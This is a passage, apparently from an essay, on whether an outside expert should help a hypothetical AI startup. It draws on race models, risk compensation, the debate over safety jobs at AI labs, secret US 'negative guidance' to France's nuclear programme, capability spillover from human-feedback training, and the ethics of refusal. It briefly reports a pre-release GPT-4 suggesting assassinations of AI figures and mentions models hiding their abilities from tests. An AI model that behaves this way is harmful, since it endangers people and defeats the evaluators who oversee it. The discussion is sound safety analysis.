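The finding about knowledge of capabilities is less secure. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which a small lead raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. The exception is a race in which a small lead is close to decisive, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assume throughout.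 An expert should not conclude from their older model that keeping capabilities private is always safer.

Newer work is divided on whether a large enough danger would make competitors slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not, because a disaster hurts every competitor no matter who causes it, so a company that expects its rival to go ahead gains little protection by holding back. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, though hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a slower pace. The effect of danger therefore depends largely on whether a firm believes that its own restraint would change what its rival does.

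*Against racing to AGI* (2025) claims that it often would, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human players compete in a short game, and those who fell behind tended to make unsafe choices. This finding is suggestive at best, because the players risked only their own losses and the analyses behind it were not preregistered. Still, it gives the expert a reason to ask which competitors would fall behind if the invented team moved ahead.

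### When a safety gain makes developers bolder

The basic calculation treats r1 as something the expert controls, but the project also affects it. Risk compensation means taking more risk elsewhere because a safety measure has made an activity safer, or made it seem safer. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the standard example, a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

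Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by AI governance researcher Robert Trager and several co-authors, in which competing companies can gain performance by accepting more risk. Suppose researchers find a way to cut the risk of a given system from 4% to 2% and tell every company. Each company could keep its system as it is, at the lower risk, or build a stronger system at the old risk of 4%. Competition can use up the whole safety gain, because a company that doesn't build the stronger system may lose to one that does.

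The result depends on whether companies were limiting performance for the sake of safety. A company already close to the most powerful system it can build has no extra performance to gain, so a safety improvement makes it safer. Small improvements are most likely to be wasted on developers that are already fairly cautious, because they can respond by becoming less cautious.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which Trager wrote with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, goes further and argues that making the riskiest versions of a technology safer may do less good than expected, or even increase the danger, if rival states are not deploying those versions. In the model it describes, Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in danger highly unlikely in practice, because it would require both a safety gain at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins the race. An expert should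 therefore expect competition to reduce a safety gain more often than reverse it.

Help can also raise the danger on net when there is only one developer. *Notes on risk compensation* models outsiders who first do an amount of safety work, S, and a developer who then chooses a level of capability, C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. If the developer avoids catastrophe, its payoff is C + k, where k is how much better it considers a world without AI than a catastrophe. It does best by choosing C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. If k is 1, two units of safety work lead to a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but four units lead to only 47%, because the developer triples capability when safety work doubles.

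The example is stark because only the developer's fear limits C. A reader of the post objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so safety work would not make them less cautious. The post's author largely agreed, but thought this could change once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The reader also argued that much safety work helps people agree on how high the risks are, which makes an unusually optimistic developer less likely to press on alone. A review of the invented team's tests could have this effect if it found serious problems.

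Help may also lead a developer to release a system too soon. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the public. Suppose the hypothetical founders would release a model with a 5% risk of disaster but not one with a 10% risk, while the public would accept 1%. An expert who lowers the model's risk from 10% to 5% raises the danger to the public from zero to 5%, because the founders will now release it. An expert who lowers it to 1% brings it to a level the public accepts, so partial safety work can be worse than either none or a lot.

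Guest and colleagues list three other ways help with alignment (making a model act as its developer intends) can backfire. It can advance capabilities faster than safeguards, give people a false sense of security, or make a system more useful to a developer with bad intentions. They still consider such work extremely valuable and expect that funders can manage these problems, for instance by using outside auditors and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after release.

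The hypothetical team is already committed to its training run, so safety advice can hardly make it train more boldly. It has not said when it will release the model, and a favourable review might well lead it to release sooner. Before the review begins, the expert should ask the founders to write down what result would stop a release.

### The dispute over safety work at AI companies

The same question arises when a researcher who fears powerful AI considers a job at a company building it, and people who work on AI safety have argued about it for years. In early 2024 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading AI companies, argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that technical safety research at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does more harm than good on average.

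Ellen's reasons fit the terms of the break-even calculation. He believes that safety methods cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models and their connections to the outside world, in which case r1 is hardly lower than r0. He also argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them. Both effects raise s1, as does "safety-washing", where a company uses its safety work to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. He warns that managers under competitive pressure can reassign people hired for safety research to other work.

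80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and advertised jobs at these companies, replied that it disagreed because it thought working at one could be the best career step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. The guidance Ellen quotes from the organisation was more cautious than this reply. In it, 80,000 Hours urged enormous care before joining a company that might do great harm, and said that whether to join depended on the person and the role. It also suggested that faster progress by careful companies might keep less careful ones out of the field.

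That last suggestion works only if some companies are much more careful than others. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for the more safety-conscious developer do not reliably improve safety when that developer is only slightly more careful than its competitors. *Against racing to AGI* adds that pushing for speed reduces safety to some extent and may lead opponents to speed up too.

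Another participant in the discussion defended joining on the ground that someone less skilled and less worried would otherwise take the job. In the calculation, s0 and r0 should then describe the company with the next-best candidate in the job, not with the job unfilled. That is correct, but it can also count against joining. A company usually makes an offer because it expects more from this person than from the next one, and if the work is harmful, a better worker does more harm. Ellen replied that the individual decision was the wrong thing to look at, because if many advisers together stopped recommending these jobs, they would show a whole community that the companies were not keeping their side of the bargain. He said he would rather see less talented people join.

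Ellen has not softened his position since. The title of his September 2025 follow-up post describes Anthropic's leading researchers as having "acted as moderate accelerationists". By contrast, *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, makes an argument that supports working inside companies. It considers a developer that is reasonable but in a hurry. Such a developer weighs each precaution against how much less useful it makes the product, so a researcher who reduces that loss makes the precaution more likely to be adopted. Better capabilities can even make the developer willing to give up more for safety. Redwood also says that this model fails where politics matters more than usefulness.

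Much of this argument is about facts that someone could collect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes that safety researchers report how their work affects general capabilities as well as safety, so that readers can see whether total risk fell. Results that regularly showed large safety gains and little change in capability would be strong evidence against Ellen's view. Companies' release records would be better evidence if they showed what a company planned before its safety staff reported a problem and what it did afterwards. 80,000 Hours would be right about those jobs if the reports mostly delayed or changed releases, while Ellen would be right if companies released on schedule and quoted the safety work in their marketing.

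Hiring records would help with the argument about replacements by showing who filled a safety post when the preferred candidate declined, and what the company then did differently. Ellen also said he knew of no researcher who had blown the whistle on one of these companies, although some people defended joining them partly because insiders could do so. Neither he nor 80,000 Hours offered systematic figures on any of these points.

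Without those figures, Ellen's claim is too broad. It covers every technical safety job at three companies, but a researcher who tests whether a model can help make a weapon changes s1 much less than one who makes the same model more pleasant to use. His case is strongest where the company treats safety work mainly as a selling point. Trager's results also suggest that safety advice may do the most good at the reckless companies Ellen would most like people to avoid, provided those companies follow it.

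### Signs of a biased estimate

An expert who wants to help can usually find numbers that justify helping. The easiest to adjust is s0, the team's chance of success without help, because believing that the project is inevitable pushes the estimate up. In the first version of the example, help with (a), (b) and (c) raised the danger from 2.0% to 2.1%. If the expert decides that the invented team would probably succeed anyway and sets s0 to 0.7, the danger without help becomes 0.7 × 4% = 2.8%, and the same help now seems to prevent a quarter of it. The team's own letter is evidence against a value that high, because the team writes that its trial runs keep failing and asks the expert why.

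Pay tends to distort the estimate in the same direction. An expert who earns a fee only by agreeing, or who would receive shares in the company, gains from believing that the help is harmless. Access can matter as much as money, because a researcher who needs a company's models for future work has a reason to report a low r1 and stay on good terms. Ellen raises a related worry that employees who spend long hours among people on the same payroll find it hard to keep an independent view of safety.

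Experts can also be biased towards refusing. Someone known for opposing AI companies may win praise for turning one down, and nobody will trace a later disaster to their refusal. Such an expert may exaggerate s1, or assume without evidence that a rival will speed up.

These errors are easier to catch if, before discussing a fee, the expert writes down s0, the reason for it and the value that would change the decision. It also helps if someone with no stake in the project then makes a separate estimate from the same records. If the two disagree about whether the hypothetical team could fix its training run alone, they can check the logs to see how quickly the team solved earlier faults.

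## Separating safety advice from the means to build

If the estimate suggests that some help would lower the danger and some would raise it, the expert needs a way to give only the first kind. One option is negative guidance, which means pointing out faults without saying how to fix them. American officials discussed it with France in the 1970s, when the French wanted help with their nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI safety is imperfect, because the Americans wanted the French weapons to work better. But the law also limited the help they could give, and their records show how hard it was to stay within that limit.

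### American help for the French bomb

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. The Atomic Energy Act restricted what Americans could tell other countries about weapon design, and in 1964 President Johnson's administration made it formal policy not to help the French nuclear programme. President Nixon secretly reversed that policy. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed this in 1989 after interviewing more than 100 former officials, and William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, later collected the declassified documents.

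France first asked the United States for help with its ballistic missiles in December 1969, according to Burr (2011) in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*. It wanted information on making the missiles more reliable, on steering them by the stars, and on re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was willing to help with reliability and materials for the re-entry vehicles. He had doubts about star navigation because it could make French missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet weapons. Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, asked the White House not to help at all.

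In March 1971 Nixon approved what his advisers called "minimal aid". The United States would help France to improve the missiles it already had, but not to develop new ones. The two governments then agreed on a procedure in which the French summarised a technical problem, the Americans replied with advice, and both sides met to follow it up.

In July 1972 the French asked for more, including smaller warheads and design help for the next generation of missiles. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, reportedly promised more than he should have, and Laird had to limit the damage. In March 1973 Nixon extended the programme to cover, among other things, protecting missiles against the effects of nuclear explosions.

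By 1973 it was hard to tell where the line drawn in 1971 fell. *Nuclear Cooperation with France* (Sonnenfeldt, 1973), a memorandum to National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger, enclosed a report by Foster on his talks in Paris that May. Foster worried that an open-ended series of questions and answers could lead to problems that neither side intended. He did not know where improving a French missile ended and designing its successor began. Among American submarine missiles, he considered the second version of Polaris clearly an improvement on the first and Poseidon clearly a new weapon, but the third version of Polaris a borderline case.

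The French defence minister, Robert Galley, made two secret visits to the United States that summer to ask for negative guidance on the trigger of a thermonuclear warhead. Kissinger described the method at their second meeting, on 31 August: "we can critique what you are doing. We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" Kissinger believed this did not need the consent of Congress, apparently because no American design would change hands. Galley agreed, saying that a choice between two ways of triggering a weapon was not a matter for Congress.

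Kissinger's aide William Hyland had warned him two weeks earlier that cooperation on warhead design would cross a line the United States had respected in all its previous dealings with France. Hyland also wrote that the French presented their questions as theoretical so that they could avoid dead ends.

The programme Kissinger received for approval in September covered six subjects. Only one, underground testing, involved what Sonnenfeldt called positive assistance, and the other five involved advice. Foster would handle the negative guidance himself, starting in mid-October, and the plan allowed those talks to expand to more general warhead problems. As safeguards, an American monitor would attend every exchange in France, a single file would record every transaction, and with one exception the Americans would pass on nothing classified as secret.

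The plan stalled almost at once. The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 damaged relations between the two governments, and at the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described Galley's new topics as dormant. In June 1975 President Ford widened the programme again, authorising more help with protecting missiles, some information on multiple warheads, and basic knowledge of how materials used in nuclear weapons behave. He still ruled out restricted design data. Weeks later the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told Ford and Kissinger that "if you could tell more to our people negatively, it would help."

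That October the White House had still not approved negative guidance on the trigger, because it feared that doing so would break the Atomic Energy Act. The French armaments chief, Jean-Laurens Delpech, thought the White House had already approved it. Sonnenfeldt had to explain that the Americans had promised only to look at the problem.

Ullman's sources were sure that the French received negative guidance, but Burr could not establish from the documents when they did. It may have begun under President Carter, when Ullman thought the cooperation was probably most intense. It may also have begun without anyone's approval. The officials who spoke to Ullman admitted that once American scientists had basic permission to talk, nobody could be sure what they told French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

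The American government never accepted that it had broken the law. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported in 1989 that the first Bush administration had confirmed sharing some nuclear weapons information since 1972 but called the cooperation entirely consistent with the Act. Ullman thought it almost certainly illegal, but conceded that most of the exchanges had avoided weapon design.

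It is also uncertain how much the help mattered. The French said that American advice on missiles had saved them time and money. Foster told Kissinger in August 1973 that the French programme was the worst of its kind in the world. If he was right, good advice could have changed a lot, but Ullman's sources considered the programme highly sophisticated. An expert who looks down on a client's engineers, as Foster did, may overestimate how much the advice helps.

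For an AI expert, the growth in scope is the more troubling part of the story. Within two and a half years, help limited to existing missiles had become a plan to comment on warhead designs, and each request looked like a modest extension of the last. Stopping was also awkward. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Visit of French Defense Minister Galley; Strategic Programs'* (1973), Foster noticed that the French took any help as a full commitment. When the Americans slowed down after the October war, French leaders complained bitterly that the Americans had gone back on their word.

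### What "that is wrong" gives away

Criticism transfers information, though Kissinger treated it as if it did not. Burr compares it to the game of twenty questions, in which a player can identify an unnamed object by asking only yes-or-no questions, because each answer rules out some of the possibilities.

Each additional yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible combinations, so n answers can distinguish up to 2^n designs. Three answers can distinguish up to eight designs, ten up to 1,024, and twenty more than a million.

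Suppose the invented team has eight equally likely explanations for its failed trial runs and needs a week to test each one. Testing them in turn, it will take 4.5 weeks on average to reach the right one. If the engineers instead ask the expert whether the fault is in the first four, and keep halving the remaining list, they will know the fault after three answers and need only a week to confirm it. The expert will have saved them 3.5 weeks on average without naming the cause.

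Not every answer is worth as much. Information theory measures an answer in bits, using the formula −log2(p), where p is the chance of getting that answer. In the invented example:

- Learning which half of the list contains the fault has p = 1/2 and gives 1 bit.
- Learning that one named explanation is wrong has p = 7/8 and gives about 0.2 bits.
- Learning that one named explanation is right has p = 1/8 and gives 3 bits, which settles the matter.

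A single "that is wrong" may therefore reveal very little. But if an expert always points out mistakes, silence also gives an answer. If the engineers describe the correct explanation and the expert does not object, they learn that it is correct and have received the 3 bits. Giving only negative guidance withholds the answer only if the expert would sometimes let a wrong idea pass, and an adviser who does that is not much use.

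Advisers can reveal more by ranking designs than by answering a yes-or-no question about each. Ranking four designs by merit picks out one of 24 possible orders, which is about 4.6 bits of information, while four yes-or-no answers give at most 4 bits. The 1973 programme let American advisers state their preferences among French approaches to penetrating missile defences, which could give the French this kind of information, as long as the advisers did not pass on American technology without approval.

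The formula is also limited because it assumes that the right design is on the list, that the expert recognises it, and that the team can then build it. A team with no workable ideas would learn from criticism only that it should look elsewhere. Negative guidance therefore helps most when a team is close to a working design, and the hypothetical team lacks only the explanation of its fault. The number of bits also does not measure how valuable the advice is, since one answer that spares a team a year on a hopeless approach is worth more than ten about trivial choices.

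Safety criticism conveys information in the same way. If the expert says that a test would not detect a model hiding its abilities, the team can rule out that test. This leaves the team with better safety tests, whereas ruling out training methods leaves it with a more powerful model. Before answering, the expert should consider which of these the answer would help the team rule out, whether or not it is phrased as criticism.

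### Nuclear locks and the people needed to explain them

The United States shared technology for locking nuclear weapons with some countries and withheld it from others, even though such locks seem to help only with safety. The best-known type, the permissive action link, prevents a weapon from detonating unless someone enters a code, and it adds nothing to the explosion.

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) argues that whether a government shares safety devices for weapons with a rival depends on the technology as well as on politics. A government can share a simple device by describing the idea, because the other side's engineers can then build their own version. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work together, which is hard to do without discussing the weapon around the device. Ding tests this on four cases.

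In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic design of the locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues use this case as a precedent for AI. They explain that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Both governments also had an interest in preventing unauthorized detonations.

In the 1990s the United States withheld its warhead locks from China. The locks had become more sophisticated and more closely tied to the design of the warhead, so explaining how to fit one meant discussing the warhead. The two countries' weapons laboratories had only recently begun to work together, and their contacts broke down at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese spying.

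Russia received more help in the same period. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together for years on the safety and security of warheads. They had time to build the trust that complex help requires. It probably also mattered that the Russians already knew how to build advanced weapons, so the Americans risked less by talking.

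Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The United States later helped it guard its nuclear sites and train staff, but withheld the advanced locks. Each side distrusted the other, and Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden means of disabling their weapons.

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from that of politics. The spying scandal might have ended cooperation with China even if the locks had been simple, and American officials had legal as well as technical reasons for caution over Pakistan. Ding's explanation is more convincing as an account of what kind of contact each device required. The French safety talks fit it well. American officials were allowed to explain the principles of permissive action links but not the details, and the 1973 programme permitted discussion of specific devices only where it would not let the French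 infer how American warheads worked.

Some AI safety measures work outside the model, and others change the model itself. For example, an expert can explain in a paragraph a rule that two people must approve any copy of the model's weights, and leave the team to set it up. But an expert who helps train a model to refuse dangerous requests will see the team's code and data and will probably have to fix problems in both. The engineers who watch will learn skills they can use for any other kind of training.

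### Which AI safety research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues sort AI safety research by a similar principle. They identify four risks of cooperation between rival states, mainly the United States and China. Joint research could advance the world's most capable systems, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

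They then rated four areas of research against these risks. Verification means methods for confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures, including safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves.

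| Area | Advances the most capable systems | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

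Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly record what all the parties already know. Infrastructure is the riskiest because it has so many uses. Computers that one partner lends for safety experiments can also train a more capable model.

The rating for evaluations matters most to an expert facing request (a). To find out the most a model can do, a tester has to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for this can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". The instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, testers still find it valuable, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Someone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use a numerical test of that ability to check whether each change has helped.

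These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and an adviser to a small company cannot adopt them unchanged. A method that every leading company already uses does nothing for the most capable systems, so it would rate as minimal in the first column. But it could greatly help the invented team, which may never have heard of it. For such a client, the second column matters more, with "rival" taken to mean the client.

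An adviser who has tested models for other companies will know things that are not public, and could reveal them by accident when describing good practice elsewhere. Test questions about biological or chemical dangers can themselves be sensitive.

### Capability spillover from safety methods

The best-known case of capability spillover is training from human feedback, which Bucknall and colleagues also use as their example. It works in three stages:

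1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns to predict their choices.
3. The first model goes through further training in which it gets a higher score for answers that the second model predicts people will prefer.

Researchers who worried about future AI systems helped develop this method because nobody can write down everything a model should and should not do. It can teach a model to decline harmful requests, and it also makes models far more pleasant to use. When OpenAI tested the method on its GPT-3 models in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of a model with 175 billion weights that was not. The training probably gave the smaller model little new knowledge but made it much better at giving people what they had asked for.

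Guest and colleagues describe how this kind of usefulness leads to more capable models. Customers pay more for a helpful model, and the developer can spend the money on training a stronger one. Competitors may also react. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products. Better models also help engineers build the next ones.

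Human feedback can make a model more helpful without making it harmless. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester using the version between these stages posed as someone who wanted to slow down AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. Because it followed instructions very well, it was more dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version.

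More recent evidence concerns the third stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. By 2025 developers were using it to improve language models' reasoning, scoring answers with automatic checks for correctness instead of human preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this training had raised an experimental model's score on a hard mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. Safety researchers are not solely responsible for such gains, because reinforcement learning is much older than their work on language models. But work on human feedback had given developers practice in applying it to large language models, and the skills they gained in making models better behaved were also useful for making them more capable.

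Guest and colleagues doubt that accidental discoveries by safety researchers speed up AI very much, because so many other people are trying to speed it up on purpose. They know of cases where this has happened, including a method for handling longer texts whose inventors credited research into the inner workings of models. But they think companies already have strong reasons to make their products more useful without outside help. This is a good argument about the industry as a whole, but it is weaker for a single team that lacks a skill its competitors have, since that team would gain from a method no matter how many other companies already use it.

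Other safety methods seem to offer more protection relative to the usefulness they add. Guest and colleagues suggest detecting unusual behaviour in a model, discouraging models from seeking more power than a task requires, and creating models that misbehave so that researchers can study them. Their reviewers disagreed about some of the examples, and the ratio may depend on the project. Work on honesty, for instance, can help reveal a deceptive model, but it can also make a chatbot more accurate on everyday questions. A rough check is to ask how much the client would pay for the method if nobody cared about safety, because the more it would pay, the more of the benefit is probably capability.

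### Sorting the four requests

The expert can go ahead with most of request (a), the review of safety tests. The expert can tell the invented team which dangers its tests miss, whether the people who run them answer to the people who train the model, and whether any result would stop a release. This advice is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, and it gives the team almost nothing it could use to train a better model.

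The expert should withhold techniques that draw out a model's best performance, even though this can make the review less helpful. If the team's test underrates the model because the engineers prompt it badly, the expert can say that the score is too low to rely on, but should not explain how to raise it. Alternatively, the expert can run the test and give the team only the result. This also keeps the team from seeing the questions in a test for weapons knowledge, which it could misuse or include in its training data.

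The expert can also advise the founders, unasked, to control who can copy the weights, record near misses, and name someone who can halt the run. These measures are the closest equivalents of the early nuclear locks. They are outside the model and easy to explain in writing, and the team can put them in place without the expert present. Being able to protect its model does make the company a better investment, but this spillover is small compared with the danger of theft.

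The expert should split request (c) and decline to help with general training to follow instructions. That training is the part customers will pay for, and the early version of GPT-4 shows what it can produce without training in what to refuse. Helping with it would also mean working closely with the team's engineers on the skills they would need to improve the model in other ways. Help with getting the model to refuse dangerous requests, or to stop when an operator tells it to, is easier to justify. The expert could start by reviewing a written plan for this, and take on practical work only if the plan is inadequate.

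Even this narrower help requires judgement. A model that refuses dangerous requests is easier to sell to large companies, and a thief who has the weights may be able to train the refusals away. The break-even calculation allowed (c) alongside (a), but only if the help did not raise the team's chance of success too much. Dividing the request makes it more likely that the help stays within that limit, but does not guarantee it.

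The expert should refuse request (d), because it contains no safety advice to separate out and because the expert's name could give outsiders the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues warn of. The French treated even limited help as a full commitment, and readers of the team's website would probably treat the expert's name the same way. Whether to allow a factual statement of what the expert reviewed depends on the terms of the review.

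The expert should also refuse to give negative guidance, which would be most tempting in response to request (b). The fault in the trial runs may be all that keeps the invented team from finishing its model, so even saying "it isn't the data" would bring the team closer. The expert may already know the cause from the log of failed runs, which they asked for to judge the project's chances. The safest reply is a written sentence that would be the same whatever the log contained, such as "I do not advise on training runs." The engineers can't infer anything about the fault from that reply, whereas in a conversation they could read out their theories and watch the expert's face.

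Sometimes the fact that warns a team of a danger also helps it build. For example, the log might show that the trial runs are failing because an intruder has broken into the team's servers and keeps interrupting them. If the expert reports the intruder, the team will fix its training run, but if the expert says nothing, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service may be able to copy whatever the team builds. The expert therefore has to decide which danger is greater. In most such cases reporting the intruder would be right, because the team would probably discover the cause eventually, and a stolen model cannot be recalled.

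## Refusing, and the case for informing people who will go ahead anyway

So far the expert has refused requests (b) and (d) and part of (c). A refusal can slow the project by withholding something it needs. It can also show the team, and anyone watching, that a competent person finds the project unacceptable. Finally, it keeps the expert from taking part in a wrong, whatever the team does next. Some historical evidence bears on the first two reasons. The third is a moral claim, which philosophers have tested using the example of an imaginary chemist.

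### Rotblat and Project Maven

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of that year it was evident that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

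The project tested its first bomb less than seven months later. Other physicists could do Rotblat's work, and his departure could hardly influence them because he was not free to explain it. Intelligence officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of spying. Their chief conceded it was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

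Some of Rotblat's colleagues also had doubts, but they stayed. Most often, they told him they wanted to see whether their calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. His case is good evidence that one replaceable person cannot slow a large project by leaving. It shows little about whether leaving works as a signal to others, because his signal never went out. Rotblat had far more influence later, when he could speak freely. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

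Google's staff publicly refused to support Project Maven, which used AI to analyse the Pentagon's drone footage. After they learned in March 2018 that the company was working on it, several resigned and thousands signed a petition, according to The Intercept (2019). Google let the contract lapse. In June 2018 it promised to refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

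The protest did not stop the work, because the Pentagon found another supplier in Palantir, a data-analysis company. The Next Web puts Google's contract at a few million dollars, and Tom's Hardware reports that Maven has since become a $13 billion programme, though the value of one contract is not comparable to that of a whole programme.

It did change Google's policy, but for less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 the company replaced its principles with looser ones and dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", despite a letter of protest signed by more than 600 employees, compared with about 4,000 in 2018. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist quoted in Fortune (2026), had spent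 two months trying to prevent the agreement and complained that Google could not veto how the Pentagon used its models.

Anthropic had declined similar terms earlier in the year, insisting on explicit restrictions against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its refusal is a more demanding test than Rotblat's because few companies can supply models of that quality, yet the Pentagon still found other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI made agreements like Google's before Google did, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP.

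In all these cases the client was rich, determined and able to find someone else. The example project is in a weaker position because it needs someone to find the fault in its trial runs, and few people have experience of training at that scale. If the expert refuses request (b), the project might be delayed by weeks or even lose the whole run, whereas if the expert refuses (d), it would probably lose only some investors and recruits. An expert who wants to slow a project should therefore consider how many other people could do the job.

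### George the chemist

If an expert refuses, plenty of other people may be able to do the work. The British philosopher Bernard Williams devised a case in which someone worse will certainly do it. The case appears in *Utilitarianism* (1973), his debate with J. J. C. Smart about the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and the strain on his wife, who has to support the family, is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will advance the research faster.

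Every consequence in the story favours taking the job, since George's family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. A utilitarian would therefore tell him to accept, and Williams complained that utilitarians treat this answer as obvious.

Williams first objected to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under this doctrine, George's duty depends on his rival's enthusiasm, which he neither shares nor controls. Williams also argued that utilitarianism undermines George's integrity, meaning his ability to live by the convictions central to his life. His opposition to these weapons is one of those convictions, and under utilitarianism he must set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results overall.

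The consequentialist reply is that the weapons' victims have more at stake than George does. If faster research led to a hundred more deaths, George's refusal to take part would not help the people who died. Consequentialists can also try to avoid telling George to accept by pointing to what the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* calls remote effects. The job might make George miserable, or his example might make it easier for the next chemist to agree. Williams was not satisfied by this, because if taking the job is right, George is mistaken to be miserable about it, and counting his conviction only as a source of misery means no longer taking it seriously.

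If George accepts the job, he does good only by doing it worse than his rival would. That doesn't carry over to request (b), because an expert who agrees to find the fault and then deliberately fails is deceiving the client, and one who succeeds has done just what the rival would have done. For request (a), the comparison with the rival favours accepting, because a conscientious reviewer who replaces a careless one does good by working hard. The replacement argument is therefore a reasonable ground for reviewing the invented team's safety tests but a bad one for repairing its training run.

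Integrity can justify a refusal even when refusing achieves nothing else, but the refusal is harder to defend when it harms other people. For example, an expert who declines to look at the safety tests purely to avoid associating with the founders leaves the public slightly less safe.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His opening example is a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do the work if he didn't.

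Glover's best-known argument concerns a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has obviously done harm. Suppose instead that each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover responds with the principle of divisibility, under which each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, even though nobody could detect that share.

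Suppose 20 experts each give the hypothetical team one small hint, and together the hints save it ten weeks. Under Glover's principle, each expert is responsible for saving the team half a week. The principle does not apply when harm occurs only once contributions pass a definite threshold, as in an election, where a single vote either decides the result or makes no difference.

It also does not settle cases of pure replacement. If one expert's answer would be enough, and another expert would give the same answer, there is no heap of small harms to divide. The expert has to estimate how likely the replacement is. Suppose the hypothetical team asks ten experts for (b), any of whom could find the fault, and one refuses. If each of the other nine has an independent 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one does is:

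1 − 0.7^9 ≈ 96%

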